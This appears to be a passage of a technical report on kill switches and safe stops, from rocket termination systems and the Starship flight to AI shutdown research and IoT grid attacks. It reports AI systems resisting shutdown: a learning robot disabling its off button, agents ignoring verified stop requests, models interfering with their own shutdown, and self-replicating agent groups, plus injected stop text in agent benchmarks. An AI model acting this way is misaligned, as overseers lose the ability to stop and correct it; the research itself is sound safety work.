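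The change could prevent an unintended termination in a phase when an abort would help nobody. But the system must then switch back on, and if it doesn't, the failure will go unnoticed unless something checks for it.

### Why nobody runs 2,995 tests

How reliable a rocket's termination system must be depends on how many people a failure could hurt. The FAA uses *conditional expected casualties*, the average number of casualties in areas outside the operator's control if a particular failure occurs, calculated as if the rocket had no termination system. An operator that relies on flight abort needs a highly reliable system if this figure is above 0.01, or one casualty per hundred such failures, for any reasonably foreseeable failure. If the highest figure is between 0.001 and 0.01, a less reliable system is enough. At or below 0.001, the rules do not require a termination system.

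A highly reliable system has long meant one with a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. The former rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) required operators to demonstrate this as a predicted reliability. Section 450.145 of the current rules still requires the design to meet it, and the FAA's guidance lets operators use 99.9% when they assess how well their abort rules work. The 2025 draft circular sets 0.900 at the same confidence for the lower tier.

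Proving 0.999 by testing alone would take a very large number of trials. If a system works with probability R each time, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is Rⁿ. For 95% confidence, n has to be so large that a system with a reliability of only 0.999 would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

That means 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 with one. Each trial uses up explosive charges and, if fully realistic, a rocket. The lower tier's 0.900 would take only 29 trials.

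Engineers therefore predict the reliability from the parts. They list the credible ways each part can fail, estimate the probabilities and combine them. Duplicate strings make the 0.999 target easier to meet. If each of two strings fails 3% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of the time, which meets the target. Showing that one string is 97% reliable takes only 99 trials without a failure.

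But this holds only if the strings fail independently. If 5% of each string's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a bad batch of batteries, this cause alone disables the system 0.15% of the time. So the pair misses the target, however many times engineers have tested each string separately.

They also test a few units under conditions harsher than they expect in flight. For the lower tier, the draft circular describes one to three of these qualification units as typical. They go through at least 16 hot-cold cycles, at temperatures 10°C beyond those the flight units must pass, as well as 18 shocks and stronger vibration than the flight units undergo. Every component that will fly then has its own, milder tests. The operator tests the complete system end to end no earlier than 14 days before the planned launch, and must repeat the test if, for example, someone disconnects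 a cable or lightning strikes.

Three passes in three trials are weak statistical evidence. They show with 95% confidence only that the reliability is above about 37%, because units with that reliability would all pass about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The harsh conditions make each pass more informative, but the argument for 0.999 still depends mainly on the analysis, which can be badly wrong if engineers have overlooked a way for the system to fail.

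Such errors matter more when there are many flights. The FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. If one in a hundred needed termination, termination systems with a reliability of 0.999 would fail about once in ten years, while systems with a reliability of 0.900 would fail ten times a year.

### The Starship flight of April 2023

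On April 20, 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from Boca Chica, Texas, on a test flight. Axios' *SpaceX's Starship must remain grounded until fixes are made, FAA says* (2023) reports that the rocket reached an altitude of about 24 miles while leaking propellant and catching fire inside. It left its planned trajectory, and its autonomous flight safety system issued the destruct command, but Starship kept flying. It broke up about four minutes after engine ignition, and SpaceX head Elon Musk said the termination system took nearly a minute to work, according to Fortune (2023).

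The onboard computer had therefore recognised the bad state and acted on it, but the rest of the mechanism did not destroy the rocket in time. Starship broke up over the Gulf of Mexico, but a vehicle moving at 500 m/s travels 25 km in 50 seconds, far enough to carry debris well outside an area that engineers had planned for a delay of a second or two.

In its letter closing the investigation, the FAA (2023) accepted the root causes that SpaceX had reported and listed the kinds of correction required. The letter calls the delay "unexpected" but does not give its cause. The 63 corrective actions cover leaks, fires and the launch pad, which broke apart at lift-off. They also include further analysis and testing of the autonomous flight safety system, as an FAA public notice (2023) confirmed the next day. SpaceX said that it had upgraded the system and, according to SpaceNews, also said that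 it had made the system more reliable.

A test that checks only whether the computer issues the command would not have revealed this fault. The FAA's later draft circular calls for a specified, repeatable time between the command and the termination action. For Starship, that interval would not include the delay if the charges fired promptly and the rocket took a long time to break up. Engineers need to measure the time until the rocket can no longer endanger the protected area.

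### Specifying a safe stop

To avoid these failures, a designer has to settle four things before the machine goes into service. One is the safe state and how the machine reaches it from each phase of its work. The patrol drone can land where it is if it is over an empty field, but over a road it first has to reach one of several landing places its operator has selected.

The stop also needs a time limit that still applies if the machine's software fails. A drone descending at 3 m/s from 50 metres lands in about 17 seconds. If it has not landed after 20 seconds, a separate cutoff can stop the rotors and release the parachute. By then the drone may be too low for the parachute to open, so the designer has to compare the harm from a short fall with the harm from a drone that keeps flying.

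Designers also have to choose how a machine responds when it loses contact. A delivery vehicle can pull over, but a ventilator should continue with its last approved settings and sound an alarm. Nobody can stop the ventilator remotely during the outage, so the nurse at the bedside needs a way to disconnect it and ventilate the patient by hand.

Finally, the designer has to decide how often operators will test the mechanism. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per year, and operators find and repair every failure at tests τ years apart, the chance that it is broken when someone needs it is about λτ/2, as long as this number is small. A cutoff that fails on average once in ten years has λ = 0.1. It would be broken in about 5% of emergencies with yearly tests, 0.4% with monthly tests, and 0.1% with weekly tests.

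These figures hold only if the test can find every fault. A relay that opens easily with no current flowing may weld shut when it has to interrupt the motors' full current. The operator should therefore secure the drone to a stand, run the motors at full power, trigger the cutoff and time how long the rotors take to stop. Explosive charges work only once, so engineers fire samples from the same batch and test the circuits of the charges that will fly.

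## Making a machine unable to resist, or unwilling

Engineers use separate relays, timers and processors to try to make a machine unable to prevent its shutdown, whatever its software does. Researchers also try to make machines unwilling to prevent it, by choosing their goals or training so that they have no reason to resist. "Unwilling" refers here to how a machine chooses its actions and does not imply feelings. For example, a program that picks actions by comparing scores has a reason to block its off switch if doing so leads to a higher score.

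Almost any goal can give a machine a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose a delivery robot's program scores each plan by the number of parcels it will deliver. The robot can deliver 40 more parcels today if it keeps running, and none if someone switches it off. If the operator is likely to switch it off, a plan that begins with locking the operator out scores higher than one that doesn't. This can happen even if nobody programs in a survival instinct. Stephen Omohundro described the problem in 2008, and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

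Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a machine may have several goals, including respect for what people want. If the robot's program deducts 1,000 parcels for locking out an operator, doing so scores worse than allowing the shutdown. Whether a machine resists depends on what its goals are and how heavily each one counts, which the general argument leaves open. Thorstad is right that having a goal does not by itself lead to resistance, but designers still have to make the deduction apply to every way of avoiding a shutdown, including ways they haven't thought of.

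### The off-switch game

Instead of penalising resistance, a designer can try to make the off switch useful to the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a robot that is considering an action and a human who can switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. Let U be the action's value to the human, which she knows and the robot can only estimate. The robot has three options:

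- It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to stop it. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action (worth U) or switches the robot off (worth 0).

A human who judges perfectly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring is then worth the average of max(U, 0), the larger of U and zero. This is never less than the average of U or less than 0, so the robot never gains by bypassing the human. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than acting without asking or switching itself off.

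Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a perfect human is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. The off switch is therefore worth 4 points to the robot.

People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, she allows the good action only with probability 1 − e and lets the bad one through with probability e. Deferring is then worth

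0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

This falls below 4 once e exceeds one third. Above that, even a robot whose only objective is what is best for the human scores higher by bypassing her.

The robot tolerates fewer human mistakes as it becomes more confident. If it puts the probability of the good outcome at 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so an error rate e of 2% is enough to make it act. If it is certain that the action is good, any chance of a mistake is enough. This holds whether or not its confidence is justified, so a robot that has confidently learned the wrong thing about people has the least reason to let them correct it.

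Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the better of the two alternatives is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the chance that the human allows the action, E[π′] is the average rate at which that chance rises with U, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human can tell good actions from bad ones. The second is the robot's expected loss if she pressed the switch at random. A designer could raise σ² artificially to make the robot defer more, but a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants is less useful. In the team's simulations, this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

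Sometimes the robot should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not have an off switch within the child's reach. But the robot's own program estimates how reliable the human is, and a faulty program may rate a competent operator as no more reliable than the toddler.

### What the game assumes

The game assumes that the robot already aims at the human's good. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2025 paper on goals that accept correction, calls giving a machine this aim a difficult open problem. A delivery robot whose only goal is to deliver parcels gains nothing from the operator's judgement, however uncertain the robot is about the traffic.

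It also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself whether to act. Their model covers only one decision, so it does not show what happens as the robot learns over months.

The human in the game also knows everything relevant to the decision. If the robot instead knew something she didn't, she might stop a good action even if she reasoned perfectly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that in such cases, giving either side more information can make the robot either more or less likely to defer. A designer therefore can't assume that a better-informed operator will make the robot more willing to defer.

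The way engineers collect human preferences can also make a machine less willing to defer to people. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines the common practice of asking people which of two answers from a language model they prefer. Someone who cannot compare the two must still choose, and may choose differently the next time. The machine can mistake this inconsistency for poor judgement, which gives it less reason to defer in the off-switch game. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that they can't compare the options.

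### Learning to avoid interruptions

Many machines learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Such a machine can learn to avoid being stopped without representing human wishes. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to switch it off and carry it in. If each trip outside counts as one task, these interruptions reduce the average reward for a trip to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner wanted it to prefer carrying boxes.

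Orseau and Armstrong call a learning program *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not change what it ultimately learns to do. It should eventually act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They model an interruption as a forced change in the program's actions rather than an event in its surroundings. Whether the program learns from the forced action depends on its learning rule.

Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward r plus a discounted value for the next state s′, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

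- Q-learning moves it towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the best action available in the next state.
- Sarsa moves it towards r + γ Q(s′, a′), using the action that the machine actually takes next.

If an operator forces a bad action, Sarsa includes it in its estimate of future reward, while Q-learning still uses the best action the machine could have taken. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, a machine can follow a routine that earns 0.9 per step, or one that earns 1 per step but passes through a place where the operator may force a step that earns nothing. With γ = 0.5, the first routine is worth 1.8. The second is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if the operator interrupts at least half the time. In that case, Sarsa learns to avoid the place where the operator can interrupt it, while Q-learning keeps to the second routine.

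Sarsa needs only a small change. When the operator forces an action, the update uses an action drawn from the machine's own policy instead. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version, like Q-learning, is safely interruptible. They also prove safe interruptibility for an idealised program that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, so great ability to learn does not by itself lead to resistance.

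Their proofs describe what happens in the long run, and they require a condition that is unacceptable for a kill mechanism. The machine has to explore enough to learn its task, so early in training a press of the button takes effect only with some probability, which then rises towards 1. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, a press in a given state would work 90% of the time at any one step after 100 visits to that state, and 99% after 10,000. If an operator needs every press to work, the guarantee no longer applies, though the machine may still learn to behave in the same way.

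Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether designers can easily adapt other methods, such as policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. They also leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, where the machine should prepare for the stop without trying to avoid it.

### Hiding the interruption

A machine cannot learn from an interruption it does not detect. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, propose a button that switches the robot's program to a simulation. The program then receives simulated sensor readings, controls a simulated body, and continues to earn reward while the operator steers the real robot to safety.

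They tested this in a small grid world. The robot earned 10 points for each step spent in a target cell and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated human regularly pressed a button that moved the robot away from the target, but the robot could disable the button. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

| Interruptions | Points per trial | Did the robot learn to disable the button? |
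|---|---|---|
| None | 9,967 | No |
| Only after training | 5,655 | No |
| During training | 9,945 | Yes |
| During training, with the simulation | 9,967 | No |

The robot that learned to disable the button used Q-learning, which Orseau and Armstrong had proved safely interruptible. A likely explanation is that their proof covers forced actions, whereas this robot's program recorded being moved away as an event in its surroundings. Engineers who rely on the proof therefore have to check both which learning rule a program uses and how it records an interruption.

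To return the robot to the real world, Riedl and Harrison's method first has a non-learning copy of the program steer it back to a place where it earns the highest reward it has received so far. When they left out this step and changed the layout and rewards, the robot disabled the button every time.

The paper does not prove that the method always works, and a grid world is far easier to simulate convincingly than a street. It also warns that the method guarantees nothing if the machine can inspect and modify the circuits or code that redirect its sensors. The machine stays unwilling to resist only while it cannot reach those parts, so they need the same protection from software as a power cutoff does.

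### Paying the machine for being stopped

A designer could also compensate the machine for the reward it loses when it is switched off. If the delivery robot expects 40 points from carrying on, it also gets 40 points when someone switches it off, so resisting gains it nothing. Stuart Armstrong proposed such "compensatory rewards", and in 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues used the idea to make a large class of machines indifferent to later changes in their goals. Researchers call this approach *utility indifference*.

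The compensating reward has to be exactly right. At 35 points, the robot still gains 5 by locking the operator out, while at 45 it gains 5 by getting someone to press the switch. Riedl and Harrison considered this kind of reward before choosing their simulation. They point out that it is difficult to calculate and that the machine must also receive it in the right states.

Even an exactly calibrated reward gives a robot no reason to protect its off switch. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares and his co-authors found that the best they could achieve was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. If such a robot's quickest route to the next parcel crosses the switch's cable, it will cut the cable to save a second. Soares and colleagues wanted a *corrigible* machine, one that accepts correction. Their definition includes a tendency to repair broken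 safety measures, but an indifferent robot has no reason to repair them.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked whether designers can build a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He calls this the *shutdown problem*.

Suppose the machine assigns a value u to what happens if nobody presses the button and p to what happens if somebody does. If the chance of a press is q, its prospects are worth

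(1 − q)u + qp = u − q(u − p).

If u is greater than p, the machine does better by lowering q, so it tries to prevent the press. If u is less than p, it does better by raising q, so it tries to cause the press. It leaves the button alone only when u and p are equal.

Thornley proves this without assuming that the machine assigns a number to every outcome. Thorstad lists the proof's six assumptions. The machine's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Its preference between two options does not depend on which others are available. It favours a higher chance of a better outcome, and moving probability between equally good outcomes makes no difference to it. It plans by working backwards from the choices it expects to make later. Finally, it cares whether it has tampered with the button only because of what follows. Benavoli and colleagues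 describe Thornley's further result that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one of the two outcomes.

The assumption about tampering is the most disputed. Thorstad compares the machine to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to, because the order changes its preference. Similarly, a machine that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent between obeying and defying a shutdown request. The request is also evidence that continuing may lead to disaster. This is a good reply for machines that care about people's wishes, but not for a machine whose goals have gone wrong. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train a machine to dislike tampering with the button. Thorstad is mainly concerned with whether machines would resist shutdown when continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe, and he holds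 that existing arguments do not show that they would. An operator who only wants to stop a faulty delivery robot needs reassurance about much more ordinary cases.

Thornley proposes a machine that has preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. It prefers delivering ten parcels in an hour to delivering five, but has no preference between running for one hour and running for two. Thorstad recounts that in 2026 Cullen and colleagues trained programs in grid worlds to choose randomly between shorter and longer runs and to collect as many coins as possible in each, and that the programs came close to the ideal in both respects.

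Thorstad objects that such a program performs worse, because it chooses the short run about as often as the long one even when the long run would bring in a thousand more coins. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds a safety objection. Such a machine treats even a very small chance of continuing after a shutdown command as certain, so it might make plans for a run that it should expect to end. The paper instead proposes a way to transform any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts shutdown without trying to prevent or cause it.

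Benavoli and colleagues would give the shutdown instruction absolute priority. A machine that gets 100 points for obeying will disobey for a task worth 101. With *lexicographic* preferences, the machine compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only when they tie, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letter only when the first letters match. No task can then outweigh the instruction. But if the priority also applies to the probability of obeying, a machine might abandon all useful work to reduce the chance of missing a stop message by one in a billion. Benavoli and colleagues also say that a machine would find it hard to learn from examples that people's preferences depend on the instruction they have just given.

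In 2026, Vincent Conitzer took the opposite approach, proposing a machine whose main goal is for someone to switch it off (*The Law of Stop*, 2026). The machine would not resist shutdown, but it would have a reason to misbehave if people switch off machines that misbehave. Its designers would have to ensure that useful work was the easiest way to get switched off.

### Asking an AI agent to stop

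AI agents built on language models read text as they work, so someone can ask them to stop. In the 2026 version of *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park built a benchmark, KILLBENCH, to test whether text on a website can halt an agent using the site for harm. It has 550 harmful prompts in eight categories. They placed the stopping text on the second page each agent visited, and tried four kinds of text on several models and types of agent. For each, they measured how often an agent halted as soon as it encountered the text, excluding runs in which it had already refused the task.

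The two most effective kinds of text halted agents 47.1% and 46.3% of the time on average, and the other two did so 22.6% and 3.7% of the time. The best result for any single combination was 98%. But on one model, adding a line to the agent's own instructions to ignore such text cut the share of all runs halted by the most effective kind from 71% to 31%. These figures are upper bounds because every agent that did not refuse at the start was certain to encounter the text, whereas an agent on a real website might never open the right page.

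The text also stopped legitimate agents. One model completed 79% of its harmless tasks without the text, but only 22% with the most effective kind. This may be worse for a website owner than an ordinary monitor's false alarms, because nearly every honest visitor's agent would encounter the text.

Operators can expect better compliance from an agent under their own control. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current models 63,000 times by inserting stop requests into records of partly finished programming and computer tasks. The agents could check a signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks, and the highest failure rate for any one model on any set was 11.7%. Some kept working even after the check confirmed the request. In the records of real developers' work, 61%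 of the failures followed a successful check.

Without a way to check signatures, the share of genuine stop requests that the worst model ignored rose to 47.5%. The researchers also hid unauthorised stop requests in files that the agents read, where the right response was to continue. One model wrongly stopped for 26 of 32 such requests, while the model that had ignored the most genuine requests never wrongly stopped. A signature check therefore reduces both kinds of error, but stopping by request still depends on the model's decision.

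In some experiments, language models have interfered with their own shutdown, though Thorstad notes that clearer instructions removed this behaviour in later tests of three leading models. Stopping a machine by request is a form of ordinary shutdown. It depends on the machine's compliance, so it is not tamper-proof against an adversary who controls the machine's software.

### Whether one aim can replace the other

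A machine that is willing to shut down still needs a protected shutdown mechanism, because its software can hang before it reads the command. *Human Control* (2023) presents a formal model that separates a machine's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, and counts the machine as shut down only when any subagents have shut down too. An AI agent can obey a command to stop and still fail to end the harm if it leaves helper programs running.

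Operators also have no reliable way to confirm that a machine is willing to stop. In one of Biyani and colleagues' sets of tasks, agents failed to stop 3.6% of the time. At that rate, an operator who asks 1,000 agents to stop should expect about 36 to continue, and cannot tell from the tests which ones. *The Law of Stop* concludes that because nobody can guarantee from inside the agent that it will stop, regulators should rely on permissions and outside layers of control that do not need its cooperation.

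How far a protected mechanism can replace a machine's willingness to shut down depends on the threat. If the software can only fail by accident, or is hostile but can act only inside the machine, a tamper-proof power cutoff works whatever the machine's goals are. But if the machine can influence people and has a reason to resist shutdown, it may try to persuade the operator not to press the button, which the cutoff can't prevent. A machine without such a reason is much less likely to try. Willingness also matters when a safe stop depends on the main software, as when a drone has to find a clear place to land before its motors shut off.

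An operator can use both, by asking the machine to stop and cutting its power if it does not. If the request fails 3.6% of the time and the cutoff 0.1%, and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 28,000 attempts. The failures are unlikely to be independent when the machine has a reason to resist, because a machine that ignores the request is also the one most likely to have interfered with the cutoff. Engineers therefore have to design and test the cutoff assuming the request has already failed.

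## Why stopping machines one at a time can fail against a group

A group of machines can often be in an unacceptable state even when each machine in it is in an acceptable one. Fitting every machine in a fleet with a working kill mechanism may therefore not make the fleet safe if the operator stops only the machines that individually enter a bad state.

### Acceptable machines in an unacceptable combination

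Suppose four electric heaters share a cable that can safely carry 10 kW, and each heater can draw up to 3 kW. Three heaters at full power draw only 9 kW, but all four draw 12 kW and overheat the cable. A monitor on any one heater never reads more than 3 kW, so it never triggers.

For a single heater i, the state xᵢ is the power it draws, and the acceptable set Aᵢ runs from 0 to 3 kW. The state of the group is the whole list (x₁, …, xₙ). The group has its own acceptable set G, which here contains every list that adds up to 10 kW or less. Checking the heaters separately is enough only if every combination of individually acceptable states lies in G:

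A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ ⊆ G.

The left side is the set of all those combinations, including (3, 3, 3, 3), which is not in G, so the condition fails. Even if each heater has a perfect power cutoff, the cable will still burn, because no heater is in a state that would trigger its cutoff.

A designer could redefine a heater's bad state to include what the other heaters are doing, which would in effect make it a rule for the group. But each monitor would then need readings from all the others, and the definition would not determine which heater to stop. Switching off any one of the four would end the overload, so switching off all four would leave the house cold unnecessarily.

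Combinations can also be dangerous when no quantity adds up across the machines. *SAFECHAIN* (Hsu, Chiang and Hsiao, 2019) studies homes whose owners link devices with simple rules. In its example, the outside light and a security camera come on when the owner's car is near, and the front door unlocks when the camera comes on. Another rule turns the camera off when the light goes off. A burglar who can fake the car's position and the light's status first reports that the car is near, which unlocks the door, and then that the light is off, which switches off the camera. The lock and the camera have both followed the owner's rules. It is acceptable for the door to be unlocked when someone is coming home, and for the camera to be off when the door is locked, but an unlocked door with the camera off lets the burglar in unrecorded.

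SAFECHAIN searches the combined states of all the devices for a route to such a combination. Ten devices with two settings each have 1,024 combined states, and 50 have about 10¹⁵. To keep the search manageable, the program skips redundant checks and starts again from the current state whenever something changes. The prototype can check 300 rules in under a second, but it needs a list of the rules, which may not exist in advance for machines that generate their own.

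### Air conditioners and the power grid

Power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment, because grids can store very little. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below normal (60 Hz in North America, 50 Hz in Europe). The inertia of the spinning generators slows this drop, and controllers raise the generators' output within seconds. If the frequency still leaves the safe range, protective relays disconnect the generators to prevent damage.

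Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated what an intruder could do to a grid by switching many internet-connected appliances on or off together. They assumed ordinary loads of 1 kW for an air conditioner and 5 kW for a water heater. The danger comes from the timing. Suppose 210,000 air conditioners each run half the time. Their total demand usually stays within half a megawatt of 105 MW if they switch independently, but jumps between 0 and 210 MW if they switch in step. A monitor on one air conditioner could record the same thing in both cases.

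Soltan and colleagues used a small model of the grid in western North America to study frequency, and detailed data on the Polish grid to study overloaded lines:

| Grid model | Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western North America, simplified | Up 30% | 90,000 | All generators disconnect, and the grid shuts down in under 10 seconds |
| Poland, summer 2008 | Up 1% | 210,000 | 263 lines fail, and 86% of demand loses power |
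| Poland, summer 2008 | Up in some places and down in others, with the total roughly constant | 80,000 | 77 lines fail, and 85% of demand loses power |
| Poland, summer 2004 | Up 1% | 180,000 | One line fails, with no outage |
| Poland, summer 2004 | Up 10% | 1.8 million | 11 lines fail, and 46% of demand loses power |

In the Polish simulations, the generators met the extra demand, but the grid operator could not control which lines carried the power. When an overloaded line disconnected, its power moved to other lines and overloaded some of them. The 2008 grid may have done worse because more of its lines were already heavily loaded. The group's acceptable set therefore depends on grid conditions that an air conditioner cannot measure.

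Stopping the appliances one by one would be difficult because the grid operator sees only the total demand in an area, not which homes are involved. The owners may not notice either, since a brief change looks like normal temperature control. Attestation would detect that an intruder had replaced an appliance's software, but Soltan and colleagues point out that an intruder could also control appliances through their owners' phones. The appliance would then be running approved software and carrying out what looks like its owner's command.

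### How realistic the blackouts are

Soltan and colleagues list several limitations of their study. Their public data may not represent other grids. They did not fully model the emergency measures that limit a failure once it has begun, so their cascades may be worst cases. Air conditioners can take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which may be too slow to cause a sudden drop in frequency, but water heaters don't have this delay. The appliances must also all be on the same grid. The Mirai malware took over about 600,000 devices, but collecting that many in one country would be much harder.

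A year later, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) repeated the exercise for a large North American grid, using a simulator that models the grid's protective equipment. *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) summarizes the earlier research as showing that existing protections prevent large-scale damage from these attacks, but challenges this conclusion, arguing that an intruder who knows the state of the grid can mount more sophisticated attacks. Route Fifty (2019) reported that an official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory considered such attacks unlikely but thought they could become more likely.

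The 86% blackout is therefore a poor forecast for a real grid. But one of the protections is automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. Even when load shedding works, some people lose power although every appliance has stayed within its own limits.

### Enough survivors to do harm

When an operator can identify all the harmful machines, the outcome depends on how many of the stops succeed. Suppose an intruder controls 1,000 devices and needs 50 of them to flood an emergency call centre with junk traffic. If each device's kill mechanism works with probability 0.9, about 100 devices keep running, twice as many as the intruder needs. If it works with probability 0.97, about 30 keep running, and the chance that 50 or more do is about 0.04% if the failures are independent.

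If it takes k machines out of n to cause harm, each machine's shutdown mechanism has to work with a probability above 1 − k/n just to bring the average number of machines still running below k. For a threshold of 50 machines out of 1,000, that probability is 0.95. For 50 out of 50,000, it is 0.999, the reliability that the FAA expects of a rocket's termination system.

Stopping machines individually works much better when causing harm takes a large share of the group. An intruder who controlled 600,000 air conditioners in Poland and needed 210,000 of them would fail if the operator stopped just over 65%, though finding the compromised units in time would be harder than stopping them.

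These calculations depend heavily on the devices failing independently. Suppose each device's mechanism is flawless, but the server that sends the stop commands is down 3% of the time. Each device still stops with probability 0.97, and the average number of devices left running is still 30. But either all the devices stop or none do, so the chance of harm is 3%, about 70 times higher than with independent failures. Testing one device at a time cannot reveal the difference, because each device passes 97% of its tests in both cases.

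Sending the command again may not help much either. Many of the 100 devices still running didn't stop the first time because of a broken receiver or a welded relay, which will probably defeat the second command too. More devices would then be left running than the ten expected if the second command also worked with probability 0.9. The operator may also have no time for a second attempt, since the simulated North American grid shut down in under ten seconds.

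### When the group replaces its losses

The machines still running are more dangerous if they can replace the ones an operator stops. Malware can spread from one device to the next, and an AI agent may be able to start new agents. Some data-centre software automatically starts a new copy of a program when the old one stops, so stopping only the program may achieve nothing.

Suppose a group doubles every two hours when nobody interferes. Each member then produces new members at an average rate of ln 2 / 2 ≈ 0.347 per hour. If operators stop each member after τ hours on average, with the same chance of a stop in every hour, the group loses a fraction 1/τ of its members per hour. Its size N changes at the rate

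dN/dt = (0.347 − 1/τ) N.

The group shrinks only if τ is less than 1/0.347, or about 2.9 hours. An average member produces one new member in that time, so operators have to notice and stop it sooner.

If each machine runs for an average of two hours before operators stop it, a group of 100 halves every 4.5 hours. If the average is four hours, the group doubles every 7.2 hours and has about 1,000 members after a day. By then operators would have stopped about 2,400 machines, so the effort might look successful if they counted only stops.

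The formula also assumes that operators stop more machines per hour as the group grows. A team that can stop only ten an hour can shrink the group only while it has fewer than about 29 members (10/0.347). A group of 40 gains almost 14 members an hour and loses ten. The team can stop the whole group if it starts early, but after a few hours' delay the group may be too large for the team to shrink. Growth slows when malware runs out of vulnerable devices, but the group may be large enough to do harm long before then.

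This limits how long the timers in ticket systems such as CIDER can be. If a machine can keep running for eight hours after its operator withdraws permission, a program that doubles every two hours can grow from one copy to 16 in that time. A two-hour maximum is short enough if the operator recognises each new member within about 50 minutes.

### When the stops themselves do the harm

The relays that disconnected the generators in the simulated blackout are also kill mechanisms. Each relay disconnects its generator to keep it from running at a damaging speed, which is the right response for a single generator. But every disconnection leaves the grid with less power, so the frequency drops further and more relays act. In the simulation, this continued until the grid shut down, even though every relay worked as designed.

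Germany created a similar risk with its solar panels. An inverter connects the panels to the grid, and German rules once required inverters on local networks to disconnect as soon as the frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. A high frequency means the grid has too much power, so one small solar installation helps by disconnecting. But by about 2011, inverters with this setting could together supply far more than 3 GW, the largest sudden loss that the European grid was designed to absorb. If the grid had a surplus of 1 GW and 9 GW of solar power disconnected at 50.2 Hz, the grid would be short by 8 GW almost at once.

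This danger came from every inverter having the same threshold, so it could arise without an intruder or a faulty inverter. Newer rules require inverters to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises from 50.2 to 51.5 Hz. A 2012 ordinance also required grid operators to have hundreds of thousands of older installations refitted. The new setting still applies to each inverter separately, but the engineers who chose it had to consider what all the inverters would do together.

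### Robotaxis that stopped together

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Driverless taxis run by Waymo came to a halt at junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a remote employee to confirm that they may go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout caused a spike in requests, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

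Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. During a December power outage in the city, just over 800 Waymo cars entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., and company data showed 1,593 stoppages there. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to count stoppages rather than cars, since some cars stopped more than once.

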